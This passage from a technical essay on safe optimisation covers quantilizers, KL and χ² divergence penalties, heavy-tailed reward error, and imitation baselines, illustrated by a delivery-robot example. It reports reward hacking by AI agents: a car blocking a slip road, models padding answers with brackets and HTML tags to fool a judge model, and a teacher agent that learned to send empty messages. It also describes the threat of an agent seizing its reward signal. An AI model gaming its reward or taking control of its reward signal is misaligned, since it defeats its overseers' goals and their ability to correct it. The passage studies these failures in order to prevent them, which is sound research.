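The guarantee is relative, so it is only as good as the baseline. If the driver causes a serious accident once in 10,000 trips, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause one in 100. A distribution over all possible plans that gives simple plans more probability would be a particularly poor baseline, because some drastic plans are simple. The baseline has to come from behaviour that people have reason to trust.

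MIRI mentions a less obvious problem that arises when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value. Suppose that, through long chains of consequences, half of the driver's trips do 1,000 units of good that the proxy doesn't record and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. The driver's average is 0. If the harmful trips score slightly higher on the proxy, a quantilizing robot with q = 0.5 will pick only those, and its average will be −1,000. The cost bound still holds, because the robot's expected cost is 1,000, twice the driver's 500. But the robot makes none of the beneficial trips that offset the driver's harm.

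Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extends Taylor's theorems to such cases. He splits the intended reward into the proxy and a hidden part that the proxy leaves out, and assumes that the hidden part averages at least −k under the baseline. If the hidden part is never above some number c, a quantilizer's expected intended reward is at least

(its expected proxy reward) − k/q − c(1−q)/q

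With k = 0, c = 1,000 and q = 0.5, the last term is the 1,000 lost in the driver's case.

A quantilizer with a suitable q gives the best guarantee of any strategy when the hidden part can be very bad but has a limit on how good it can be. If the hidden part has a limit on how bad it can be but none on how good, either maximising the proxy or copying the baseline gives a better guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only copying the baseline gives any guarantee. In *When to use quantilization*, a post from the same year, Carey argues that this last case fits a fully general autonomous task, whose effects could spread very far. Quantilizers therefore seem better suited to narrow tasks, where a person can express everything important either in the proxy or through their own behaviour.

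### Choosing q

When c = 0, the proxy never understates the intended reward, and the guarantee is the expected proxy reward minus k/q. A smaller q raises the expected proxy reward but also raises k/q, so it improves the guarantee only if some actions are both fairly common under the baseline and much better than average.

Suppose the driver also uses a side passage, which has a proxy reward of 8, on 10% of trips. In the bad case, the proxy overstates the shortcut's reward by 40. If the proxy is otherwise accurate, k = 0.001 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.004.

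| q | Expected proxy reward | k/q | Guaranteed intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.305 | 0.004 | 5.301 |
| 0.1 | 8.02 | 0.04 | 7.98 |
| 0.01 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 7.8 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The best of these values is q = 0.1, which gives the robot nearly all the benefit of the side passage. It is also fairly robust. If the shortcut were certain to be bad, k would be 0.04, and the guarantee at q = 0.1 would fall only to 7.62. At q = 0.01 it would fall to 4.2, which is worse than copying the driver.

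Without the side passage, no intermediate value of q would be best. The guarantee would be 5 + (0.005 − k)/q, so the robot should always take the shortcut if k is below 0.005 and copy the driver if k is above it. The switch happens when the probability of the bad case is 1/8, the same threshold as for a robot that maximises expected intended reward. The quantilizer can act without estimating the danger, but its designer has to estimate it to choose q well. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) also studies quantilizers, and leaves open the question of when an agent could adjust its own threshold as it learns.

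### Many decisions in a row

A quantilizer that treats each decision separately can lose its guarantee over a sequence of decisions. Suppose the driver leaves a trolley by the fire exit on 10% of trips, independently each time. One trolley is harmless, but ten in a row would block the exit, which happens with probability 10^−10 when the driver makes the trips. If leaving a trolley there saves a little time, a robot with q = 0.1 on each trip will leave one every time and is certain to block the exit. The probability has risen by a factor of (1/q)^10 instead of 1/q.

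If the costs of separate decisions are additive, this can't happen, and the total expected cost is at most 1/q times the baseline's. The danger comes from actions that are harmless on their own but harmful in combination.

The designer can restore the full guarantee by quantilizing over whole sequences, but the robot then gains much less. Over 1,000 trips, the driver takes the shortcut once on average. The best 1% of the driver's possible sequences contain about 4.4 shortcut trips on average, whereas a robot that quantilized each trip at q = 0.01 would take the shortcut about 100 times. Finding a good sequence also requires a much larger search.

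Kosoy found a middle way for Markov decision processes, environments in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. She assumes that harm consists of a penalty for each state the agent visits. The agent then chooses the policy π that maximises

(average proxy reward under π) − k × max over states s of [share of time π spends in s / share of time the baseline spends in s]

Both the average and the shares discount later steps. The ratio plays the role of 1/q, and k again measures how far the proxy overstates the intended reward under the baseline. A state that the baseline never visits has an infinite ratio, so the agent avoids it. Rare combinations are also penalised if the state records them. If the state included the number of trolleys by the exit, the robot would incur a large penalty for reaching ten.

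With ordinary discounting, the best policy of this kind can depend on the present state alone, but it may have to choose randomly between actions, which an ordinary optimal policy never needs to do. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, shows that such a policy can be found exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The calculation requires a known baseline and a known environment with finitely many states.

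### Quantilizers in three games

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies. In one, a car had to reach the top of a hill quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy was how far it leaned. The third was a pinball game in which a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The proxy was the score, and the intended reward was the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball.

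People supplied 901 runs of the car task, 3,835 of the hopping task and 380 of pinball. Carey trained each quantilizer to imitate the runs with the highest proxy scores, and compared it with an agent that imitated all the runs and one that maximised the proxy by reinforcement learning. In all three tasks the maximiser scored well on the proxy but badly on the intended reward, on which the quantilizers beat it.

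Quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than imitation at hopping, but larger values of q made little difference. In the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theorem gave them a guarantee only in pinball. The agents were approximate quantilizers, since they learned from samples of the baseline and copied them imperfectly. The top 1% of the pinball runs would be only about four games. The results support quantilizing over maximising a bad proxy, but give little reason to prefer it to imitating people.

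### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling comes close to a quantilizer, although LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a design someone could build. Best-of-N can return a given answer only if it is among the language model's N draws, and the probability of that is at most N times the answer's probability in a single draw. Best-of-N therefore satisfies the same cost bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

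Best-of-100 sampling uses slightly less of this allowance. Applied to the driver's trips, it would take the shortcut 1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5% of the time, compared with 10% for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. In about 37% of cases, none of the 100 draws is in the top 1%, so the chosen trip isn't either.

The difference matters more when a developer has spare computing power. In best-of-N, every extra sample loosens the bound. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could draw 10,000 answers and pick one at random from the best 100. Drawing a million and picking at random from the best 10,000 would only make it a more accurate 0.01-quantilizer. Very small values of q take a lot of computation, though, because it takes about 1/q draws to find even one answer in the top fraction.

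*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-$N$ Inference-time Scaling* (2026) gives a small example of what a loose bound can allow. A safety filter rejects some answers, and best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer from the rest. Of all answers, 39% are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe but pass, and the other 60% are unsafe and rejected. The safe answers have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors are much larger on the unsafe ones, so a few of those get extremely high scores. With one sample, 2.3% of the accepted choices were unsafe. With 8,192 samples, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward fell from about 0.786 to 0.200.

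About 2.5% of the answers that pass the filter are unsafe. A quantilizer that picked from the top 10% of these answers (q = 0.1) would therefore choose an unsafe one at most 25% of the time, however badly the reward model overrated them, and its average true reward would be at least 0.65. At q = 0.025 or below, the bound would not rule out choosing unsafe answers every time. In the researchers' control tests, the effect disappeared when no unsafe answers both passed the filter and received large overestimates. The example shows how the failure works, but not how often it occurs in real systems, because the researchers chose the error sizes.

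*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) corrects the scores by penalising answers about which the reward model is uncertain, rather than keeping the choice close to what the language model would normally say. Like an ensemble of reward models, this method misses errors that don't show up as uncertainty. The quantilizer's cap also guards against those errors, but it limits good rare answers as strictly as bad ones.

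## Penalising divergence from a baseline policy

A quantilizer puts a hard cap on how much more often than its baseline an agent may take any action. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually set a softer limit. They let the model move as far from its baseline as it likes but charge it for the distance. Training then looks for the policy π that maximises

(expected proxy reward under π) − τ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

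Here π₀ is the baseline, normally the same model before this stage of training, and τ sets how strongly departures from it are penalised. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average of ln(π(a)/π₀(a)) over actions a drawn from π. Marklund and colleagues used the same objective for their result on gentle optimisation, with λ in place of 1/τ.

### The solution and its Bayesian reading

The best policy has a simple formula:

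π*(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/τ) / Z

where r(a) is the proxy reward and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = τ ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + τ ln Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the objective into

τ ln Z − τ × KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never above 0, and it reaches 0 only when π equals π*.

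The driver takes the shortcut once in 1,000 trips, and the shortcut's proxy reward is 5 higher than the corridor's. The penalty therefore multiplies the driver's odds of taking the shortcut by exp(5/τ).

| τ | Chance of taking the shortcut | KL divergence (nats) | Expected intended reward if the shortcut is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27% | 0.001 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 1.2% | 0.02 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.51 | 0.5 |
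| 0.72 | 50% | 2.8 | −12.5 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 6.4 | −28.5 |

Halving τ from 1 to 0.5 turns a robot that mostly stays in the corridor into one that almost never does.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula as Bayes' rule. The baseline is the prior, exp(r(a)/τ) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. Subtracting 10 from both proxy rewards leaves the policy unchanged and puts every likelihood between 0 and 1, so each can be read as the probability that the action counts as optimal. At τ = 0.72, this probability is 1 for the shortcut and about 1 in 1,000 for the corridor. The driver's prior odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the corridor cancel the ratio of the likelihoods, so the robot takes each route half the time.

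Korbak and colleagues were mainly concerned with variety rather than safety. Without a penalty, the best policy gives all its probability to the single output with the highest reward. That policy would be a poor language model even if the reward were perfect, and in practice training without the penalty makes text repetitive and less fluent. Part of the penalty's success therefore comes from keeping text varied and fluent rather than from making the agent cautious.

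The prior here is over actions, whereas the priors in earlier sections were over world-models or rewards. The robot has no belief about whether the shortcut is dangerous. It treats the proxy as valid evidence, with τ setting its strength. If the proxy is wrong, even a perfect update leads to the wrong policy. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this error, choosing a bad target, from failing to reach the target in training. They concede that the Bayesian view gives limited guidance on choosing settings such as τ.

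The size of an error also matters more with this penalty than with a quantilizer. Suppose the driver cuts through a loading yard once in a million trips, and a fault gives this route a proxy reward of 20. At τ = 0.72, the robot would drive through the yard on 99.8% of trips. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000 trips, because it uses the rewards only to rank the routes.

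### Two ways to measure distance

An alternative to KL divergence is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ²(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a)²/π₀(a) − 1

If the driver takes the shortcut on 1 trip in 1,000 and the robot takes it on 1 in 2, the KL divergence is 2.8 nats and the χ² divergence is about 249. If the driver took it only once in a million trips, the KL divergence would roughly double to 6.2 nats, while χ² would rise a thousandfold to about 250,000. KL divergence grows more slowly because it uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, whereas χ² uses the ratio itself. A KL penalty is therefore a weak deterrent against actions that the baseline almost never takes.

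### Proxies that correlate with the intended reward

A proxy reward is usually least reliable for actions that the baseline policy rarely takes. Laidlaw and colleagues account for this in their definition of reward hacking. They call a reward function a proxy if its correlation ρ with the intended reward is above 0 across the states and actions that the baseline policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less intended reward than the baseline.

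In one example, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The designer wants short journeys and uses average speed as the proxy, which works well for ordinary driving. A car that maximises average speed stops on the slip road and blocks it, so traffic on the motorway flows freely while the cars behind the stopped car wait indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so it barely affects the correlation between average speed and short journeys in ordinary driving.

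Unlike Skalse and colleagues' definition of an unhackable reward, this one allows proxies that are very wrong in places the baseline rarely visits. It also excludes rewards that were never reasonable. If the delivery robot can choose only between the corridor and a bad shortcut, the correlation is −1, and the reward does not count as a proxy. Adding the side passage, which is worth 8 and which the driver uses on 10% of trips, raises the correlation to about 0.49, because the proxy is then wrong only about the rare choice.

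For any policy π that stays within what the baseline sometimes does, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

(gain in intended reward)/σ ≥ (1/ρ) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σ̃ − √((1−ρ²) × χ²)]

Gains are relative to the baseline, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the intended and proxy rewards under it.

The proof shows why χ² appears. It rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the baseline, and defines the error as the proxy minus ρ times the intended reward. The error then has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ² under the baseline. Moving to π changes its mean by the sum, over all states and actions, of the error times the change in probability. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that sum is at most the error's standard deviation times √χ². An error confined to a rare action can be very large without adding much variance, so a useful bound has to penalise heavily any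 policy that makes rare actions common.

In the example with the side passage, the bound guarantees that a robot that always uses the passage gains at least 1.0 per trip over the driver, and its actual gain is 2.7. For a robot that always takes the shortcut, the bound is about −65, so it doesn't guarantee any gain.

The bound suggests maximising the expected proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ̃√(1−ρ²). Here λ is about 0.79, and the best policy uses the side passage on 98.3% of trips and the shortcut on 1.7%. If the shortcut is bad, it earns 7.3 per trip, against the driver's 5.3. A KL penalty achieves at most 5.7, at a τ of about 1.5. A τ high enough to keep the shortcut rare also keeps the robot out of the side passage on more than half its trips.

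This comparison assumes that the designer knows ρ, which depends on the intended reward. The designer could estimate ρ by judging a sample of the baseline's behaviour. For a learned reward model, Laidlaw and colleagues show that the correlation is at least 1 − ε if the mean squared error is at most a share ε of the variance of the intended reward. However, a sample of 500 of the driver's trips has a 61% chance of containing no shortcut. The proxy would look perfect on such a sample, so λ would be 0 and the robot would take the shortcut every time.

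A positive correlation does not guarantee that the bound can be used to show an improvement, even when one exists. For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy beats the baseline on both rewards but the bound never rises above 0. In these cases, the bound prevents reward hacking only by giving the designer no grounds for leaving the baseline.

### Why actions are not enough

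The χ² in this bound compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later visits counting for less. Penalties in language-model training instead compare the probabilities of actions in each state. Over a long task, a policy can stay close to the baseline by one comparison and move far from it by the other.

Suppose the baseline leaves a good state with probability 1% per step and never returns. A policy that leaves with probability 2% has almost the same action probabilities, and its KL divergence from the baseline in that state is only 0.004 nats per step. But in an example from a proof by Laidlaw and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.99, this policy spends a third less of its discounted time in the good state. They prove that for any penalty in a broad class based on action probabilities, including KL and χ², there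 is an environment where some policy improves the penalised objective but lowers the intended reward.

The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time. Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

Occupancy measures are harder to calculate, so the researchers train a second network to distinguish the states and actions the current policy visits from those the baseline visits. Its output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies, and they subtract a penalty based on this estimate from the reward.

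They tested the method in four realistic settings:

- A traffic simulation reproduced the motorway example.
- A pandemic simulation had an agent set the level of lockdown, with a proxy that left out political costs.
- In a simulation of patients with diabetes, an agent gave insulin. The proxy emphasised the cost of insulin and the intended reward measured the patient's health.
- A language model trained against a reward model with 70 million parameters, while one with 8 billion stood in for the intended reward.

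The table shows the median intended reward over five runs, using the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
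| KL on occupancy (best version) | −1.25 | −10.24 | −48.9 | same as on actions |
| χ² on occupancy (best version) | −1.15 | −10.68 | −47.6 | same as on actions |
| Trained on the intended reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty was disastrous in every setting. Most of the improvement came from penalising occupancy instead of actions, and the choice between χ² and KL mattered less. In the pandemic simulation, KL on occupancy did better than χ². For the language model, χ² was more reliable. With a χ² penalty, the model's answers beat the baseline's in 52% to 54% of comparisons in every run, whereas one of the five runs with a KL penalty fell to 12%.

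The researchers chose the best penalty strength by looking at the intended reward, which a real designer cannot do. A poor choice can undo the penalty's benefit. In the traffic simulation, cutting the strength of the χ² penalty on occupancy to a quarter of its best value lowered the median intended reward from −1.15 to −54.35, almost as bad as using no penalty.

### When the error has a heavy tail

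*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail even when it keeps the policy extremely close to the baseline. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The result depends on the tail of the proxy reward's distribution, which describes how quickly very high scores become rare under the baseline. A tail is heavy if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

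Suppose the probability that a baseline output's score exceeds x is 1/x³. A policy could behave like the baseline except that it produces outputs scoring above some threshold t with probability 10/t. These outputs add at least 10 to the average score, whatever t is. With this heavy tail, the policy's KL divergence from the baseline shrinks towards 0 as t grows. With a light exponential tail, where the probability is e^−x, it stays near 10 nats.

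| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail | χ² divergence, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | about 10 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | about 10 | 100,000,000 |

Replacing the 10 with a large enough number raises the average to any level. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite mean, and any choice of reward level and KL limit, some policy has an average proxy reward above that level and a KL divergence below that limit. If real quality has a light tail and the extreme scores come from errors, a policy this close to the baseline is hardly any better than the baseline, however high its average proxy reward.

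If the error and the real quality are independent, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the expected quality of the best policy without limit.

Assuming that a proxy's errors are independent of quality is a strong condition. Kwa and colleagues consider a proxy that is right on average at every level of quality and whose errors are light-tailed but occur only on mediocre outputs. Selecting for very high scores then picks mediocre outputs with large errors, so quality stops improving. Real reward models often have errors that depend on quality, such as the preference for lists in Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles.

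The result is consistent with Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. A tail of 1/x³ is heavy but has a finite variance, and the last column of the table shows that χ² divergence grows as KL divergence approaches zero. A limit on χ² divergence would therefore rule out these policies. If the tail is heavy enough to make the variance infinite, as with 1/x², the correlation is undefined and the χ² bound no longer applies. Applying the KL penalty to occupancy instead of actions doesn't help here, because the weakness is in KL divergence itself.

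Kwa and colleagues tested which case real systems resemble by using two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores looked light-tailed, though one model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best one they found in 1% of its answers would diverge from the baseline by about 13 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so that input would not work for this kind of exploit. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, and a light tail in the total score only suggests a light tail in the error.

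The theorem also proves only that such policies exist, and training may never find them. A designer can prevent the problem by capping the reward, but a cap causes trouble when extreme outcomes can occur. A trading agent with capped rewards and losses has no reason to prefer a bad loss to a ruinous one if both exceed the cap.

### Training without the penalty

Developers of language models have begun to drop the KL penalty for some tasks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) reports that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out when training on rule-based rewards, such as a check that a mathematical answer is correct. The Kimi team kept it for stability. The penalty slows learning, and its benefit was already in doubt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports a finding that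 an explicit penalty yields more proxy reward than stopping training at the same KL divergence, but no more true reward.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the penalty selectively when training image generators, which can learn to render legible text at the expense of everything else in the picture. It penalises only images whose proxy score ranks far above their scores from two other reward models. The paper reports that penalising about 10% of images was enough to prevent reward hacking. Like an ensemble, the method misses errors that all the reward models share.

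He and colleagues also replace the baseline from time to time with a recent copy of the model. If each round of training reaches its optimum, every reset multiplies the probabilities by exp(r(a)/τ) again, so i rounds have the same effect as one round with a penalty of τ/i. In Bayesian terms, this is equivalent to updating on the same evidence i times. A delivery robot with τ = 5 would take the shortcut on 0.27% of trips after one round and 96% after ten. But when Ackermann and colleagues tested resets separately on summaries of Reddit posts, a small model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, which lowering the penalty alone did not achieve.

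Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to how training proceeds. After the reward levels off, further training moves the model to a flatter region, where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward. They argue that a proxy is more accurate there. If the true reward changes gradually between similar outputs, a sharp peak in the proxy must be an error. Their gradient regularisation therefore drops the KL penalty and maximises

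(expected proxy reward) − γ × (squared length of its gradient)

The gradient measures how steeply the expected reward changes with the model's parameters, and γ (here not a discount factor) sets the strength of the penalty. In their largest test with a learned reward model, on a 3-billion-parameter model, this method won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers, compared with 52.8% for training with a KL penalty and 44.2% for training without any penalty.

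Their experiments on school mathematics show when dropping the KL penalty is risky. The reward came either from fixed rules or from a language model acting as judge. These are the percentages of test problems solved:

| Training | Rules, 0.5 billion parameters | Rules, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
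| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

When fixed rules supplied the reward, the KL penalty made the smaller model worse and barely affected the larger one. When a judge model supplied it, training without a penalty left the larger model far worse than before. Ackermann and colleagues saw models exploit the judge by adding needless brackets and new HTML tags. The evidence supports dropping the penalty where the reward is hard to exploit, but not where a learned model supplies it. All of these models are small, and the theory behind the new method assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens.

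Gradient regularisation also removes the link to a trusted baseline. Ackermann and colleagues warn that it may favour flat but wrong maxima, although they did not observe any. The bad shortcut could be one, because its proxy reward is 10 however the robot drives it. The error would then create no sharp peak for the regularisation to penalise, and the robot would take the shortcut. A KL penalty with τ = 2 would keep the robot off the shortcut on almost 99% of trips, provided π₀ describes the driver correctly and has not picked up errors through imitation.

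## Baseline policies learned by imitation

The driver's log records which routes the driver took, but not how likely each one was, and nobody has a formula for how a person drives or writes. Designers therefore train a model to predict the trusted person and use that model as π₀. For a language model, the baseline is usually a network trained to predict human text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that using a predictive model in place of the person's actual policy can undo the protection of a KL penalty, even if the person is completely trustworthy and the model predicts them well.

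### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Let π_H be the person's policy, ξ the imitator's and π the agent's. Training the imitator on the person's actions makes KL(π_H ‖ ξ) small, because it penalises the imitator for giving a low probability to something the person did. The KL penalty then keeps KL(π ‖ ξ) small. But safety depends on KL(π ‖ π_H), which can be infinite no matter how small the other two divergences are.

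Suppose the driver never takes the shortcut, but the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001. The driver's divergence from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. A robot that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the driver, because it sometimes takes the shortcut and the driver never does. If the robot instead pursues the proxy reward with a penalty strength of 0.5, it takes the shortcut on 96% of trips, the same rate as if the driver really took it once in 1,000 trips.

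More data corrects this error slowly. Suppose a simple Bayesian imitator has a prior that makes every rate of shortcut use equally likely. After n trips, all by the corridor, it assigns the shortcut a probability of 1/(n+2) on the next trip. The penalty for a robot that is certain to take the shortcut on that trip is about 6.9 nats after 1,000 corridor trips and 13.8 nats after a million, so a thousand times as much data only doubles the penalty.

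### Why drastic behaviour stays cheap

An imitator with a richer set of models must also allow for the driver changing routes for good on trip 1,001, or when the building first gets a new lift, because nothing in the log contradicts this. Under a simplicity prior, such a hypothesis keeps a meaningful weight if the change is easy to describe.

The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies this to the agent's reward. Let E be any event that happens now for the first time. For every value v below the best that the agent could expect from here on, there is a policy π whose expected value is above v and which satisfies

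KL(π ‖ ξ) ≤ Δ bits, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v × ξ(history)) + d

K is description length, U is the utility the agent maximises, such as the sum of its proxy rewards, and ξ(history) is the probability that the Bayesian mixture gives to everything so far. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The divergence is measured over all the agent's remaining actions up to a fixed horizon, under the worst sequence of observations. One bit is about 0.69 nats. The bound does not depend on how the person behaves.

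The proof takes each model of the person and builds a variant that makes the same predictions until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and follows it. The product v × ξ(history) determines when the search stops, and v can be adjusted to make that product a simple number. The variant's program is at most Δ bits longer than the original's, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times as large. Because the two make the same predictions until E happens, the evidence up to then doesn't change their relative weights. Variants that now pursue reward therefore hold at least a fraction 2^−Δ of the imitator's belief, and the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the imitator's is thus at most Δ bits.

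Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent relied on the same kind of variant, avoiding a novel event when it couldn't rule out that disaster would follow. But when an imitator can't rule out that the person would act drastically after a novel event, the agent can act that way itself with only a small penalty for departing from the imitator.

The theorem proves only that a high-reward policy exists within the budget. But an ideal agent does at least as well as any policy within its budget, so a budget of Δ bits lets it earn nearly the maximum reward. Cohen and colleagues assume that this is dangerous, because the surest way to earn that much may be to take control of the reward signal and stop people from interfering.

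### One payment for a lasting change

The agent can copy the imitator until a suitable event occurs, using none of its KL budget while it waits. The event need not be dramatic, since reaching a particular date is itself unprecedented. The complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in the last month of someone's life with the simplest in their second month, and the later one is only slightly more complex. A capable agent could also create a new situation with a single unusual action, which would use some of the budget.

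The delivery robot example shows how much the incentives change when the penalty is one-off instead of applying to every shortcut. If the driver takes the shortcut on 1 trip in 1,000, independently each time, a robot with this baseline incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats for every shortcut. At a penalty strength of 2, it loses 13.8 units of reward to gain 5, so it nearly always takes the corridor. If the baseline is instead a Bayesian imitator and Δ is 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, the total penalty for switching permanently to the shortcut is at most 1,386 units of reward. At 5 units per trip, the robot makes up for this after 278 trips, and each later trip adds another 5 units.

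A thousand bits is only 125 bytes, which seems small for a program that contains a general search. Cohen and colleagues call d small but give no figure for it. If Δ is several thousand bits, a budget of 20 nats is far too small for the theorem to apply, and the danger is greatest for agents that act for a long time under a per-step penalty. But a bad policy much simpler than a general search, such as always taking the shortcut, may require far fewer nats than the bound.

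The theorem also describes an imitator that no computer can run, because it considers every computable model. Cohen and colleagues reply that this ideal imitator represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure in it is a warning about systems that get closer to it. They also cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs. If real networks share that preference only loosely, they might rule out some simple behaviours that the ideal imitator cannot.

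Total variation distance, which adds up differences in probability rather than ratios, would be a worse constraint than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a limit on this distance, only actions that are optimal for the proxy become more likely than under the baseline. This holds even if the baseline copies the person perfectly. With a limit of 0.1, the robot could move 10% of its probability from the corridor to a route that the driver never uses. A KL limit at least rules out any action that has zero probability under the baseline.

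A quantilizer can restrict a drastic course of action more strictly than a KL limit does. Suppose the imitator gives that course of action a probability of 2^−30. A KL limit of 21 nats would let the agent follow it every time. A quantilizer over whole lifetimes with q = 0.01 would follow it at most about once in 10 million lifetimes, but it would also gain much less from ordinary improvements.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

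Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, without further training on human preferences, wrote the student's lines and also served as the teacher's baseline policy. A separate classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). Later rewards counted as much as earlier ones, so the agent could increase its total reward by fitting in more exchanges.

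The usual method penalises KL divergence on each token with a fixed coefficient, but the researchers couldn't find a coefficient that worked. Once the agent discovered a high-reward strategy, the penalty became too small to matter, and raising it prevented the agent from learning anything. They instead capped the total KL divergence for the whole conversation and let the agent choose how to distribute it across tokens. The cap rose gradually during the first 3 million training steps to its final value of 10 or 20 nats. Three runs used 20 nats. Four used 10, and the researchers discarded one of these because its agent had learned to get much less reward than the others.

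With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student replied with empty messages too, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing so that more of these exchanges fitted into the conversation. Ten nats were too few for it to change the spacing or ensure that the student stayed silent, but it still used most of them to move towards silence, with moderate success.

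Agents used most of their divergence budget in the first few messages. After several empty messages, Mixtral predicts another, so sending one adds almost no divergence. When the researchers doubled the length of the conversation without raising the budget, the divergence per token halved. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with a budget of 20. The researchers conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the average per token.

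GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and usually preferred the one with less optimisation:

| Judge's question | Baseline chosen over 20 nats | Baseline chosen over 10 nats | 10 nats chosen over 20 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which teacher is better? | 88.7% | 84.7% | 82.3% |
| Which is more complex or unpredictable? | 96.0% | 71.0% | 85.7% |

The experiment supports the claims that an imitator gives some probability to behaviour people would not show, that it is slow to rule out simple behaviour, and that reinforcement learning can exploit this. It doesn't test whether reward-maximising policies are simple in general. Silence is a simple policy and probably the best here, but being the best is not what makes it simple. The experiment also involves no unprecedented event, and Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator, although its training objective is the one a Bayesian would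 choose.

The evidence that the agent departed from human behaviour is also indirect. A divergence of 10 nats allows the agent to permanently adopt a behaviour that the imitator shows in about 1 in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they infer that the agent's behaviour diverged more from that of humans than from that of Mixtral. This is a reasonable guess, but they could not measure the probability that a human teacher would behave this way. A test with an artificial demonstrator whose probabilities are known could distinguish errors of imitation from the ordinary weakness of a KL limit when the reward is flawed. The conference version by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) makes the same claims, and nobody seems to have published a replication.

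### Using the lowest plausible probability

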